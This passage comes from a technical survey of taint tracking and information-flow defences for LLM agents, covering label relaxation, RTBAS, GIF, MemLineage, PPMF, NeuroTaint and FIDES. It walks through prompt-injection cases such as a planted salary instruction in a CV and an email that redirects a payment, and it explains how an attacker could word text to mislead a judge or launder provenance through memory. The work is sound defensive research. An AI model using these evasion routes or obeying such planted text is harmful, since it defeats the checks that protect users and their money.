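Here x is the prompt, y is the answer the model wrote from the full context C, and λ is the tolerance. U measures how well the model predicts y. It is the negative of *perplexity*, which is 1 if the model is certain of every token in the answer and rises as the model becomes less sure. The whole procedure has four steps:

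1. The model answers from the full context.
2. The algorithm starts from the join of all the labels and tries each label that is slightly less restrictive. It removes the documents above that label and checks how well the model still predicts its answer.
3. If the loss is within λ, the algorithm tries even less restrictive labels. If not, it abandons that line of search.
4. The application picks one of the labels that the algorithm couldn't relax further. The model answers again from the matching smaller context, and the system returns only this new answer, with the new label.

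With two labels, the system only has to test whether the output is just as likely without the untrusted inputs. In one example from the paper, a user asks how many people live in New York City. A trusted page gives 8.4 million, an untrusted page gives about 8 million, and the model answers 8.4 million. That answer is just as likely without the untrusted page, so the system can regenerate it from the trusted page and label it trusted.

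The search takes longer when there are more labels. Fourteen documents with different labels can be combined in 16,384 ways. The algorithm can safely abandon a line of search only if adding documents never makes the model worse at predicting its answer. Irrelevant text can make these predictions worse, so the algorithm may miss some acceptable labels.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on two Llama 2 models. The table shows the results with two labels. The third column covers only cases where a less restrictive label was correct, and the last gives the share of relaxed labels that should have stayed restrictive. The news figures assume the system always finds the relevant articles. With a realistic search, 30% of relaxed labels were wrong for the smaller model and 26% for the larger.

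| Test | Model size | Correctly relaxed | Wrongly relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 7 billion parameters | 57% | 23% |
| News articles | 70 billion | 39% | 19% |
| Agent conversations | 7 billion | 85% | 6% |
| Agent conversations | 70 billion | 95% | 10% |

The news test had 647 questions where the label could be relaxed, but the agent test had only 20, so 95% means 19 conversations. In a harder test with 14 separately labelled documents per question, the search found exactly the right combinations for 86% of questions. Asking the larger model which documents it had used gave the right answer for 13%. Asking worked much better on the agent conversations, where it correctly relaxed 80% of labels. It also worked better with larger models, so current models would probably do better than Llama 2.

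Setting the tolerance λ too high or too low made the labels much less accurate. The news articles needed a higher λ than the test with 14 documents, and the agent conversations used λ = 0.2. A developer would therefore have to tune λ for each kind of task.

### Choosing the relevant text before the agent acts

Before the agent chooses an action, Zhong and colleagues' system, RTBAS, uses a screener to pick the parts of the history that the next step needs. The system joins the labels of those parts and hides every message whose label is more restrictive than the joined label. The agent then chooses its next tool call using only the remaining messages. If the joined label is too restrictive for that tool, the system asks the user to confirm.

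The system hides messages by label, not by relevance. If the screener picks one untrusted email, the agent can see all the other untrusted text too, and the tool call gets an untrusted label. If the screener picks only trusted text, the agent sees no untrusted text.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. In one, the system puts numbered markers around each part of the history, and a language model acting as a judge lists the parts that matter for the next step.

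The other screener uses attention. The agent drafts a message from the full history, and a small open model then processes the same text. For each pair of input token and output word, the screener estimates how much harder the word would be to predict if the token were hidden. It summarises these scores for each part of the history and passes the summary to a small neural network, which classifies the part as relevant or not. The network was trained on 40 AgentDojo cases and was right 81% of the time on test data.

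A simple cut-off on the scores would have worked less well. In an early study, which scaled the scores so that the highest-scoring token gets 1, 74–86% of the scores for unrelated data were below 0.2. However, 14% of the scores for data that GPT-4o's tool calls used were also below 0.2, as were 44% for data that Claude's used.

RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy in AgentDojo's 629 attack cases. Compared with an undefended agent under attack, an agent using RTBAS completed less than 1% fewer tasks with the judge and 3% fewer with the attention screener. Without attacks, it completed 10% fewer with the judge and 7.4% fewer with the attention screener. In these tests, any call that needed confirmation was skipped, so the agent would have completed more tasks if a user had approved some of those calls. It did worst on the Slack tasks, completing 22% with the judge and 33% with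 the attention screener, because many of them require it to act on content from a website.

A separate test covered private data in 37 shopping, payment and flight-booking tasks. The table converts the published rates into numbers of tasks.

| Method | Asked for confirmation unnecessarily | Failed to ask when it should have |
|---|---|---|
| Hide all private data | 0 | 19 |
| Confirm every tool call | 11 | 0 |
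| RTBAS with judge | 3 | 4 |
| RTBAS with attention | 6 | 4 |

The last column doesn't count leaks, because when RTBAS wrongly decides that the agent doesn't need a credit card number, it hides the number and the booking fails. When the user refused every confirmation request, the agent completed 40% of tasks with the judge and 43% with the attention screener, compared with 35% when the system hid all private data.

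The attention screener did less well at identifying which data a call had used. It gave exactly the right set of labels for 57% of tool calls, the same share as assuming that every call used all the available private data. The judge got 70% right. Both screeners roughly doubled the running time on the banking tasks, from 4.4 seconds to 8.7 with attention and 9.7 with the judge.

### Measuring flow inside the model

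GIF, which Štorek and colleagues published in June 2026, uses the model's internal computations to calculate how much each part of the prompt influences the output. Suppose we add a small random change U, with variance τ, to one passage's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens, and the model then produces its next token Y. GIF defines the flow from the passage as the *mutual information* I(U; Y), which measures how much an observer could learn about U by seeing Y. It is zero if U has no effect on the probabilities of the next token.

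Calculating this exactly would mean averaging over every possible change, so GIF uses an approximation:

GIF = ½ log det(I + τM) = ½ Σ log(1 + τλᵢ), with M = JᵀWᵀFWJ.

The matrix J describes how a small change in the passage moves the model's internal state, and W turns that state into a score for each possible token. F describes how changes in those scores affect the token probabilities p, and equals diag(p) − ppᵀ. Each λᵢ (an eigenvalue of M, unrelated to the tolerance λ above) is large if a tiny change to the passage in some direction shifts the probabilities a lot. To save computation, the tool estimates the sum of the eigenvalues from a few random probes instead of building all of M.

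Štorek and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that screens job applications. A CV contains a planted instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. GIF estimates that 82 bits flowed to the recommendation from the planted instruction, 27 from the company's hiring criteria and 16 from the remaining text.

They also prove that the measure is *locally sound*, which means that

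I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ) as τ → 0.

As the random changes become very small, any amount by which GIF underestimates the true flow shrinks faster than τ. A computer has checked the proof, which assumes that the model's internal state responds smoothly to small changes.

This is much weaker than the soundness a taint tracker needs. The theorem covers only tiny shifts in the numbers that represent a passage, and most of those shifts correspond to no actual text. It doesn't cover large changes, such as replacing 9082 with 4417 or deleting the email. It also doesn't bound the error at any particular τ, so an email can score near zero even if it determined the payment.

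This can easily happen when the model is confident. Suppose the model is choosing between Acme's two accounts and gives the new one probability p. Let g be the sensitivity of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), to small changes in the email. The sum of the values λᵢ is then

p(1 − p)g².

For the same sensitivity g, this is 0.25g² if p is 50%, 0.0099g² if p is 99%, and 0.0001g² if p is 99.99%. An email that pushes p close to 100% can therefore get a lower score than one that leaves it near 50%.

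Xu and colleagues found that such confidence is common. For one in five of its outputs, Qwen3-8B gave less than 1% of the probability to other tokens. They compared methods by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen real flow above a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is guessing). On the most confident outputs, their own tool, Sightline, scored 0.19 to 0.34 higher than the kind of signal that GIF uses.

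GIF partly avoids this problem by ranking passages within a single prompt. In the two-account example, the factor p(1 − p) is the same for every passage, so it doesn't affect their order. Štorek and colleagues tested these rankings on six models. For each run, they calculated what share of the k highest-ranked tokens came from the attacker's text or, in the privacy test, from private data. They then measured how well this share separated runs with a violation from runs without one. The table gives the average AUROC for GIF and for their own version of RTBAS's attention score.

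| Benchmark | GIF, k = 5 | GIF, k = 50 | Attention, k = 5 | Attention, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (planted instructions) | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| MSB (planted instructions) | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM (private data) | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

GIF clearly ranks passages better than attention does, but the comparison leaves out RTBAS's hiding step, which makes that system secure. The scoring also requires knowing which tokens belong to the attack, information that isn't available to a real tracker. A tracker also has to keep or drop each label, and a ranking alone isn't enough to determine which, because every prompt has a highest-ranked passage, even when none of the text is harmful.

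Štorek and colleagues therefore give the one to three highest-scoring passages to another language model, which allows or denies the action. Across the models and measures they tried, these judges performed between 0.97 and 1.22 times as well as the same models reading the full record of the run. With a single passage, a judge used 27–37% as many tokens on the two benchmarks with planted instructions. A model other than the agent's own can also score the passages. Using one with 0.6 billion parameters changed F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, by at most 0.7 points.

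### Two entries that say the same thing

Many attribution methods remove one input at a time and check whether the output becomes less likely. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the usual *leave-one-out* score for input i as

sᵢ = log p(y | C) − log p(y | C without i).

Suppose three separate memory entries contain Acme's details. The contract notes give the account ending in 4417. An entry from March, based on the email, says Acme now uses the account ending in 9082, and a note from an April session repeats this. The agent proposes to pay 9082, and the probabilities are as follows.

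| Entries in the context | Probability of choosing 9082 | Score of what was removed |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 98% | |
| Without the contract notes | 99% | −0.01 |
| Without the March entry | 98% | 0 |
| Without the April note | 98% | 0 |
| Without the March entry and the April note | 1% | 4.6 |

Removing either copy alone changes nothing because the model can still read the other. Both copies therefore score zero, although together they decide where the money goes. A tracker that drops the labels of inputs that score zero would label the payment trusted. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* describes a rule that attributes an answer to knowledge from the model's training if no input has a positive score, which would also be wrong here.

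Such duplicates are common in memories that only add entries, as Mem0 now does, because an agent that discusses an email may save its contents again. A search for entries about Acme will tend to return both copies, since they match the request equally well. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) similarly found that when the answer to a question about a long document also appeared on another page, a standard keyword search returned both the original page and a copy in its top five results half the time. In a separate test, hiding one region at a time made the original passage look unnecessary for 41–56% of items, although hiding every copy changed the answer.

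Xu and colleagues tested leave-one-out on prompts with duplicated content, where it had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.69. Sightline, which learns to identify the inputs an output used from the model's attention, scored at least 0.99. *Cited but Unused* (2026) reports a similar range for leave-one-out, 0.54 to 0.67, at identifying whether a claim came from the retrieved text. The model may also have learned a fact in training, which then acts as another copy that leave-one-out can't remove.

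A method can detect duplicates by removing inputs in groups. *Shapley values* do this by averaging an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. If we ignore the contract notes, each copy in the example would get half of the joint score, or 2.3. Siddiqui and colleagues used Shapley values as an extra filter in their test with 14 documents, and the share of exactly correct results rose from 81% to 86%. Removing random groups can still fail. *Cited but Unused* also tested ContextCite, which removes random combinations of inputs and fits a simple model to the results. With 64 combinations per claim, its AUROC on one model was 0.51, about the same as guessing.

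The search by Siddiqui and colleagues handles the Acme example if both copies are labelled untrusted. It removes them together, which makes the account number very unlikely, so the payment keeps its untrusted label. But if the April note has lost its label, the search removes only the March entry. The model still outputs 9082, so the payment gets a trusted label. Running the model again doesn't help, because the same number is still in the April note.

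Siddiqui and colleagues describe a similar case as an advantage. If a university's IT department repeats a command that first appeared on an untrusted website, the system can label the command trusted because a trusted source has endorsed it. This is reasonable if the department checked the command. But an agent doesn't verify an email by copying it into its notes, so the notes shouldn't count as a second source.

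### Writing the output again

The threshold test alone can't justify a cleaner label for an output that already exists. Suppose the agent has written a payment instruction 30 tokens long, and the model was certain of every token when it could read the email. Without the email, it is still certain of 29 tokens, but the probability of the account number falls from 1 to q. The perplexity rises from 1 to q^(−1/30), so with λ = 0.2 the instruction passes the test if

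q ≥ 1.2^(−30) ≈ 0.004.

An account number with a 0.5% chance of appearing without the email would pass, because the other 29 tokens dilute the change. If the tracker then put a trusted label on the original instruction, the company would pay the account given in the email.

Siddiqui and colleagues avoid this by discarding the original output. Their system runs the model again without the untrusted documents, and the new instruction will almost certainly name a different account. If the labels are correct, nothing in the email can have influenced the new output, because the model didn't read the email when writing it. The wrongly relaxed labels in their tests could therefore make an answer worse but couldn't give a trusted label to untrusted content. They compare the approach to *secure multi-execution*, an older technique that runs a program once for each security level and replaces any data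 above that level with dummy values.

An influence score for the original output has no such effect. It only estimates how the output came about, and if the estimate is wrong, the output still contains the email's account number but is labeled clean. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty by attaching a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each label.

Xu and colleagues do the same for a whole set of outputs, using labelled examples from other software projects to choose a cut-off that limits how often their tool, Sightline, misses a real flow. With a target of 1%, Sightline missed about 1% of real flows and removed 44–66% of the false ones. Since only about 13 of every 100 inputs in their prompts went unused, the tool would correctly drop six to nine of every 100 labels and wrongly drop about one. The limit applies on average, to calls that resemble the examples, so it does not cover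 an attacker who keeps rewriting an email until its label disappears.

Regeneration produces worse answers when the remaining context lacks necessary information. In the agent conversations where the untrusted document was necessary, the new answers scored 0.31 to 0.34 lower than the originals on how well they matched the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores barely changed where the document was unnecessary.

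The merged Acme entry has the same problem, because hiding it leaves the agent with no account to pay. Regeneration works only if the memory system has kept the contract notes separately. The system must also delete the first draft, because if the draft stays in the transcript with a clean label, a later job could extract the email's account number from it and save it to memory.

The system does not need to search for the right label if the developer knows in advance which label an action requires. For example, a payment tool might accept only trusted arguments. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the system can then retrieve only documents at or below that label and call the model once. Their search is most useful for text whose later use nobody knows yet, which includes most notes in an agent's memory.

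### Emails written to mislead the judge

An attacker can write text to mislead the judge as well as the agent. The email about Acme's new account could end with "This message is for information only; payment details come from the signed contract." If a tracker uses a judge to score a finished payment, and the judge's score relies on this sentence, the payment to 9082 loses its untrusted label.

Zhong and colleagues reply that a mistaken screener can't compromise RTBAS's security, because the agent never sees the text that the system hides. Siddiqui and colleagues make the same argument about their search. If the misleading sentence works, the system hides the email and the agent pays the contract account. An attacker can also make untrusted text seem essential. The label then stays, so either the user gets an unnecessary confirmation request or the agent can't finish its task. Siddiqui and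 colleagues recognise that attackers can degrade the service this way.

These replies are convincing about the content of the new output. They don't cover the decision about what to hide, because the system makes that decision after reading the restricted text. If a secret document determines whether an output is labelled public or secret, anyone who can see whether the output was published learns something about the document, even if the output contains none of it. This is another implicit flow. With two labels, each call can reveal at most one bit this way, but with 14 separately labelled documents it could reveal up to 14 bits. For a payment check, this is a small risk compared with a forged account number, but it could matter for confidential data if an attacker can make the agent repeat the call many times.

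GIF doesn't regenerate anything, so its decisions depend on the score and on the model that judges the highlighted passages. If an attacker writes a passage to persuade that judge, GIF may select that passage for the judge to read. The attacks in AgentDojo and MSB are designed to make an agent misuse its tools, not to lower a GIF score, so the results don't show how well the method would resist an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker might also be able to test different wordings with little compute, because a very small model gave nearly the same results.

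Regeneration also depends on correct labels. In one AgentDojo case, text labelled as the user's own contained a planted instruction, and RTBAS didn't track it. A memory system can create the same problem when it saves an output with a label missing. The next model call treats that entry as trusted, and the mistake carries over into every later summary that uses it.

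## How errors build up over chains of summaries

An email from March can affect a payment in June through a series of notes, each of which a model wrote after reading the one before. A tracker that estimates influence one model call at a time must keep the email's label at every step, so a small error rate per call can become a large one for the memory as a whole.

### Ten steps at 95%

Suppose a tracker keeps a real link between an entry and its parent 95% of the time. If errors at different steps are independent, a label survives n steps with probability 0.95ⁿ. After ten steps this is about 0.60, so the tracker has lost about four labels in ten. To keep 95% of labels over ten steps, it would have to keep 99.5% of real links at each step.

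False links add up in the same way. Suppose each prompt also contains one labelled entry that has no effect on the new note, and the tracker wrongly links that entry to the note 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false link in n steps is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 0.40 after ten steps.

| Steps | Real link survives every step | At least one false link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 3 | 86% | 14% |
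| 5 | 77% | 23% |
| 10 | 60% | 40% |
| 20 | 36% | 64% |

When a tracker both loses labels and adds false ones, its labels soon become unreliable. Suppose the tracker is right 95% of the time at each step, and there are 100 notes, each at the end of a ten-step chain, ten of which go back to an untrusted email. On average, about seven of those ten have a label at the end, and so do about 30 of the other 90. (The first number is seven instead of six because a false link sometimes restores a lost label.) Only about one label in five is correct.

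Errors are unlikely to be independent. Some notes are easier to trace than others, which raises the share of labels that survive a long chain. If the tracker keeps every link in half of the chains and 90% of links in the rest, it averages 95% per step, and 67% of labels survive ten steps, compared with 60% if every chain had the same 95% rate. Differences between steps lower the share. If nine steps keep every label and one loses half, the average is also 95%, but only 50% of labels survive.

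A software fault can break the assumption completely. The IBM merging code that Jayaram and colleagues describe would have dropped an unlisted label at the first merge, however accurate the other steps were. They also found an error in the other direction, where the first version of the code for counting supporting lessons counted a lesson twice if the merging model listed it twice. The system now keeps, word for word, any lesson that the model leaves out of a merge. This would be a good rule for a taint tracker, because an unchanged entry can keep its own label and has been through one fewer rewrite.

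### Error rates for a single entry

Measured error rates for a single entry can be far above 5%. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) studied 400 memory entries that models had written from long conversations, 200 from each of two collections. Each entry cited its source passages. Two language models judged whether those passages supported the whole entry, and another assessment settled disagreements.

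The cited passages were insufficient to support 42.5% of entries in one collection and 51.0% in the other. When Liu and Zhao added up to 12 earlier passages from a keyword search, about 60% of those entries turned out to be supported. So for 112 of the 400 entries (28%), the evidence existed but the citations omitted some of it.

If a tracker missed 28% of real links at each step, only 37% of labels would survive three steps. But the study measured factual support, not taint labels. An entry with an incomplete list of citations would still get the right label if it cited the one untrusted passage. The result is a good reason not to rely on citations alone to decide what an entry came from, but it doesn't apply to software that records everything in the prompt.

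A link to a single parent isn't always enough either. Of the 201 entries that their citations supported, 39 needed several passages together. A tracker that kept only the best-matching passage would have an incomplete record for about one in five of these entries.

Liu and Zhao also followed entries through repeated rewriting and counted how often the stated time of an event changed, or its status as planned, uncertain or done.

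| Model and type of change | When first extracted | By the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, timing | 8.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma, planned, uncertain or done | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen, timing | 7.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen, planned, uncertain or done | 12.0% | 92.6% |

These errors grew faster than independent errors would have. If Gemma's error rate had stayed at 8.4% each round, about 36% of entries would have had the wrong timing after five rounds. The comparison is rough because the entries and the models' settings also differed between rounds, but it suggests that the calculation with a constant error rate can underestimate the errors. The request in the Acme email became a plain statement in the same way, which makes the entry harder to match with the original.

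Having another model check each entry introduces more errors. On the 391 entries with a clear reference answer, the checking models accepted at least 59% of the unsupported ones in every set-up. When Liu and Zhao made the check more detailed by asking the checkers to confirm four additional statements, all of them true, the share of valid entries accepted fell from 97% to 36% with Llama and from 93% to 3% with Gemma, but hardly changed with Qwen.

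### A threshold on every link

MemLineage, the system that signs memory entries together with their parents, also gives each parent link a weight between 0 and 1. The weight estimates how much the parent influenced the new entry. MemLineage ignores links at or below a threshold τ and passes on the riskiest label from the rest. For an entry c with parents p, the rule is

trust(c) = max over p of [w(p, c) > τ] · trust(p).

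The bracket equals 1 if the weight is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Despite its name, the trust value is higher for riskier text. It is 0 for trusted text, 1 for text derived from trusted parents, 2 for text derived from untrusted ones and 3 for outside text. If no link has a weight above the threshold, the entry gets a trust value of 0 and counts as trusted.

Suppose the merged Acme entry has a link of weight 0.8 to the contract notes and one of weight 0.4 to the email. With a threshold of 0.3, both links count, so the entry gets the email's value of 3. With a threshold of 0.5, only the notes count and the entry is trusted. A higher threshold therefore makes the tracker more permissive, though someone configuring it could easily assume the opposite.

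*MemLineage* offers three ways to set the weights. The simplest gives a weight of 1 to everything the agent had retrieved, which has the same effect as the join. The second uses another language model to score each parent. The third adds up attention inside the model that wrote the entry. It requires access to that model's internals, and the paper doesn't test it.

The scoring model reads at most 20 possible parents, and only the first 2,000 bytes of each, so that an attacker can't overwhelm it with text. As a result, words near the end of a long email can influence the note without affecting the email's score. If the connection to the scoring model fails, MemLineage uses a low weight. The paper describes this as the safe choice, but under its own rule a network failure would remove the label unless the threshold is even lower than that weight.

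The paper proves the *Untrusted-Path Persistence* theorem. If a chain of links starts at an entry with a value of 2 or more, and every link has a weight above τ, then the last entry also has a value of 2 or more. The proof goes one link at a time. An untrusted parent with a strong link always contributes its value to the maximum, so its child can't get a lower one. The result holds for chains of any length and any number of sessions.

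The guarantee depends mainly on the condition that every link is strong. If every retrieved entry gets a weight of 1, every link the system records meets this condition, but the labels then spread as widely as under the join. If a scoring model sets the weights, the condition holds only when the model scores every real link in the chain above the threshold. *MemLineage* does not prove a lower bound on how often that happens.

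### Weights that fall at each step

To test long chains, *MemLineage* used a schedule in which the weight of the k-th link is

wₖ = 0.9 × 0.7^(k−1).

| Link | Weight | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | label kept | label kept |
| 2 | 0.630 | label kept | label kept |
| 3 | 0.441 | label kept | label lost |
| 4 | 0.309 | label kept | already lost |
| 5 | 0.216 | label lost | already lost |

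The published tests covered chains of one, two, three and five links, and the fourth row is calculated from the formula. With a threshold of 0.5, a test on a chain of one or two links would show no problem, but a third summary would be marked trusted. Every later summary of that entry would then start with a clean label.

The paper concludes that a developer should set the threshold to suit the longest chain the system allows, and recommends at most 0.1 for chains of five links under this schedule. Even a threshold of 0.1 would fail at the eighth link, where the weight is 0.074. This is a problem for long-term memory, where an entry may be rewritten for as long as the agent is in use.

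A script, not a model, produced these weights, so the test shows how the rule handles a given set of weights but not how long labels last in practice. There is no obvious reason for real scores to fall in this way, though the paper calls the schedule realistic. Each weight describes the link between an entry and its immediate parent, and a fifth summary may follow the fourth as closely as the first followed the email. If a real model's scores varied around a steady level, each link would have some chance of falling below the threshold, and the earlier calculation with 0.95ⁿ would be a better guide.

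Weights can also be too low in a short chain. In another scripted test, with a threshold of 0.3, an untrusted parent had a weight of 0.2 alongside trusted parents with high weights, and the attacker's action went ahead. MemLineage blocked the action when the untrusted parent's weight was 0.5. A weight could easily be too low in an overview of eight suppliers where only one account number came from the email. A model that scores parents by their influence on the whole text might give the email a low weight, although a payment to Acme would use only that number from the overview.

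### The cost of failing closed

A developer can reverse the default so that an entry with no strong link counts as untrusted, which is called *failing closed*. The tracker still misses as many links, but in a chain where each entry has one parent, an email's descendants now stay untrusted even if the tracker misses a link. However, if the tracker misses 5% of links to trusted parents, about 40% of clean entries will be wrongly marked untrusted after ten steps.

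Failing closed also does not help when an entry has one strong link to a trusted source. In the merged Acme entry, the link to the contract notes is above the 0.5 threshold, so the entry counts as trusted under either default. Only a lower threshold would restore the email's label.

*MemLineage* therefore adds two stricter settings. One counts every recorded link that has a positive weight, and the other lowers the threshold for entries that have been summarized several times. Each setting stopped the scripted attack it was designed for and still allowed all four of the paper's harmless tasks.

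However, the harmless tasks couldn't have revealed the main drawback of a lower threshold. Overtainting causes harm when a sensitive action has an irrelevant untrusted parent, and none of these tasks included that combination. If every positive weight counts, one email in the supplier overview can again taint the details of all eight suppliers, unless the system checks individual arguments separately.

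*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of missing labels in a system that fails closed. Its memory layer, PPMF, takes labels from the channel the text arrived through and from recorded user confirmations, never from the wording of a memory. Sending an email or making a payment requires a confirmed entry. PPMF treats a missing label as the lowest level of trust.

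In tests based on 726 recorded agent runs, removing 20% of the source labels let no unauthorised action through, but the agent completed only 81% of the legitimate ones. The loss was about as large as the share of missing labels. It would probably be larger for actions that depend on several entries. If an action needed three entries, and each had an independent 20% chance of lacking its label, only 51% of such actions would go through.

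A failed memory lookup has the same effect as a missing label. In one test with 20 distracting entries added to memory for each run, the agent found the necessary confirmation and completed the action 79% of the time when it retrieved ten entries, and 99% of the time when it retrieved 20.

Failing closed can't help when a label is wrong rather than missing. 8.8% of attacks succeeded when 10% of confirmations were forged, and 11.2% succeeded when 10% of the risk labels on actions were lowered.

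The PPMF paper also tests a check that infers missing sources from the text of the memories. A strict version blocked every legitimate action, and a permissive one let through 98% of attacks. The text didn't reliably show the source because the summaries had presented outside material as the user's own history or as an established procedure. In the tests based on AgentDojo, 96% to 100% of the summaries of attack material did this.

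### Comparing both ends of the chain

Another approach is to keep the original text and compare it directly with the final action. NeuroTaint, which Cai and colleagues built, does this for finished runs. (It is unrelated to Neutaint, a tool for ordinary programs.) This removes the need to judge influence separately at every rewrite, but the original text and the final action may have little in common.

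NeuroTaint records tool calls in a *provenance graph*, whose links show how labelled material moved from one call to another. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint stores the labels with it. It also writes the whole graph to disk at the end of a session and loads it again at the start of the next. Retrieving an entry restores its labels but doesn't raise an alarm. NeuroTaint waits until the agent performs a sensitive action, finds every source that the graph connects to it, and looks for each source's text in the action's arguments. It does this in four stages, from the cheapest to the most general:

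1. **Marker.** NeuroTaint adds a unique random code to the source text and checks whether the code appears in the action. This gives no false alarms but works only if the model copies the code.
2. **Shared wording.** It finds the longest sequence that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by that of the shorter text. A result of 0.15 or more counts as a match.
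3. **Similar meaning.** A small language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and NeuroTaint measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The usual threshold is 0.60.
4. **Fragments.** It splits a long source into pieces and compares each with the action, so that one relevant paragraph doesn't get lost in a long web page.

If none of these stages finds a match, NeuroTaint looks for an implicit flow by asking a language model whether the agent would have made the same call if neutral text had replaced the source. Both the answer and its confidence score are the model's own estimates. The test also examines one source at a time, so duplicates can mislead it, as they do leave-one-out scoring.

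In the Acme example, the second stage would probably match the account ending in 9082, because the number appears in both the email and the payment. Suppose instead that the agent pays the contract account, with the description "Acme packaging invoice". The email is also about Acme's invoices, so the third stage might rate the email and the description as similar even though nothing carried over from the email to the payment.

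A memory search makes such coincidences common because it selects entries that resemble the current task. Cai and colleagues therefore raised the similarity threshold to 0.85 for retrieved material. The higher threshold should reduce false alarms, but an entry that a model has rewritten several times is also less likely to meet it.

### The TaintBench results

To test NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, material from an outside source is supposed to reach or change a sensitive action. In the other half, a source and a sensitive action are both present but unconnected. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and a scenario counted as detected if NeuroTaint flagged it in at least three of five runs.

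NeuroTaint raised 16 false alarms and missed 13 real flows, for a precision of 92% and a recall of 94%. FIDES, used as a detector on the same scenarios, raised 106 false alarms and missed 92 flows.

| Type of scenario | Scenarios | NeuroTaint errors | FIDES errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flow through several rewrites | 42 | 7 missed | 11 missed |
| Real flow across sessions or agents | 30 | 2 missed | 25 missed |
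| Source changed the action, no text carried over | 40 | 3 missed | 23 missed |
| Other real flows | 88 | 1 missed | 33 missed |
| No flow, but source and action share a topic | 14 | 14 false alarms | 9 false alarms |
| No flow, and the model could already know the answer | 6 | 1 false alarm | 3 false alarms |
| Other scenarios with no flow | 180 | 1 false alarm | 94 false alarms |

NeuroTaint missed most of these cases because repeated paraphrasing had left too little of the source's meaning to reach the threshold. Almost all its false alarms came from scenarios in which the source and the action merely shared a topic. It flagged all 14 of those, but only two of the other 186 harmless scenarios.

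The 92% precision therefore depends heavily on how few harmless scenarios shared a topic. If all 200 had been like those 14, and NeuroTaint had flagged them all, its precision would have been 48%. An agent's memory is probably closer to this case than TaintBench is, because retrieved entries usually share a topic with the task.

The thresholds may also have helped NeuroTaint. Cai and colleagues used a similarity threshold of 0.95 for what they call safe-control policies. If these policies were for the harmless scenarios, NeuroTaint had an advantage there that no real system could have, since nobody knows in advance which runs are harmless.

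On Mem0, NeuroTaint raised no false alarms but found seven of ten real flows, its lowest recall on any of the 20 frameworks. The stricter threshold for retrieved text may be one reason for the low recall. But with only ten flows, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89%. Recall was also higher, at nine in ten, on two other frameworks that rely on memory, Letta and LangChain's memory component.

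NeuroTaint's developers also wrote and labelled the benchmark. Two of them reviewed every scenario, and they finalised the labels before comparing the tools, so they could not have changed labels to suit the results. But they may still have written scenarios around the kinds of flow NeuroTaint looks for. The labels are also based on what each scenario was designed to do, and they stay the same whatever happens in a run. If the agent ignores the planted text, a tracker that correctly reports no flow is marked as having missed one. This probably explains much of the fall in recall to 55% when the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Cai and colleagues say that model may have blocked some attacks before the sensitive action.

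FIDES was at a disadvantage because its designers built it to enforce a policy while an agent runs, not to detect flows afterwards. In this test, it treated a path from a source to a sensitive action as evidence of a flow. If any influence counts as dependence, many of its 106 false alarms aren't errors. It also doesn't keep labels between runs, which explains its poor results across sessions. It raised no alarms on four frameworks, which accounted for 40 of its 92 misses. That seems to reflect how the test connected FIDES to those frameworks more than a weakness of label tracking. The two tools did almost equally well on InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two older benchmarks that score unsafe actions instead of flows.

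Testing on an even split of real and harmless flows also makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. NeuroTaint flagged 8% of harmless scenarios. If only one action in 100 depended on an outside source, that rate would produce about eight false alarms for every real one, a precision of 11%.

A second check can remove false alarms, but it also dismisses some real flows. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged, it dismissed all 16 false alarms and eight of the 187 real flows, which lowered overall recall from 93.5% to 89.5%. With GPT-4.1 mini as the reviewer, recall fell to 63%. The reviewers had to decide whether an action was unsafe enough to block, so some of the real flows they dismissed may have been harmless.

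NeuroTaint's audit takes about a quarter of a second per run on average, but it starts only after the run has finished. The company could use it to find out that a payment had depended on the email, but not to stop the payment.

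## Keeping stored untrusted text away from the planner

When a model reads an email together with the user's request, a tracker has to estimate what the model did with the email. Some agent designs avoid this problem by never showing the email to the model that chooses actions. Most of them follow the *dual LLM pattern*, which Simon Willison described in 2023. One model, the *planner*, reads the user's request and decides which tools to call. A separate *quarantined model* reads untrusted text but has no tools. The planner can pass the text around by name without reading it, much as a program using LIO can pass on a sealed value without opening it.

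### Hidden variables in FIDES

When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each part with the label of the conversation so far. If a part is more restricted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. In tests reported in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the planner could read the trusted fields of an email but saw variable names in place of the subject and body. The conversation's label doesn't rise, so one email no longer restricts everything the agent does afterwards.

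The planner can pass a variable to a tool as an argument. FIDES replaces the variable with the hidden text when the call runs, and the text keeps its own label. A policy can therefore treat the parts of a call differently. For a payment, it could require a trusted account number and a trusted decision to pay, but accept an untrusted description of the invoice.

For some tasks, the planner needs information from the hidden text. If a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar, the planner has to know whether the emails contain a request. It has the quarantined model answer this as yes or no, then reads the variable that holds the answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the meeting details into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

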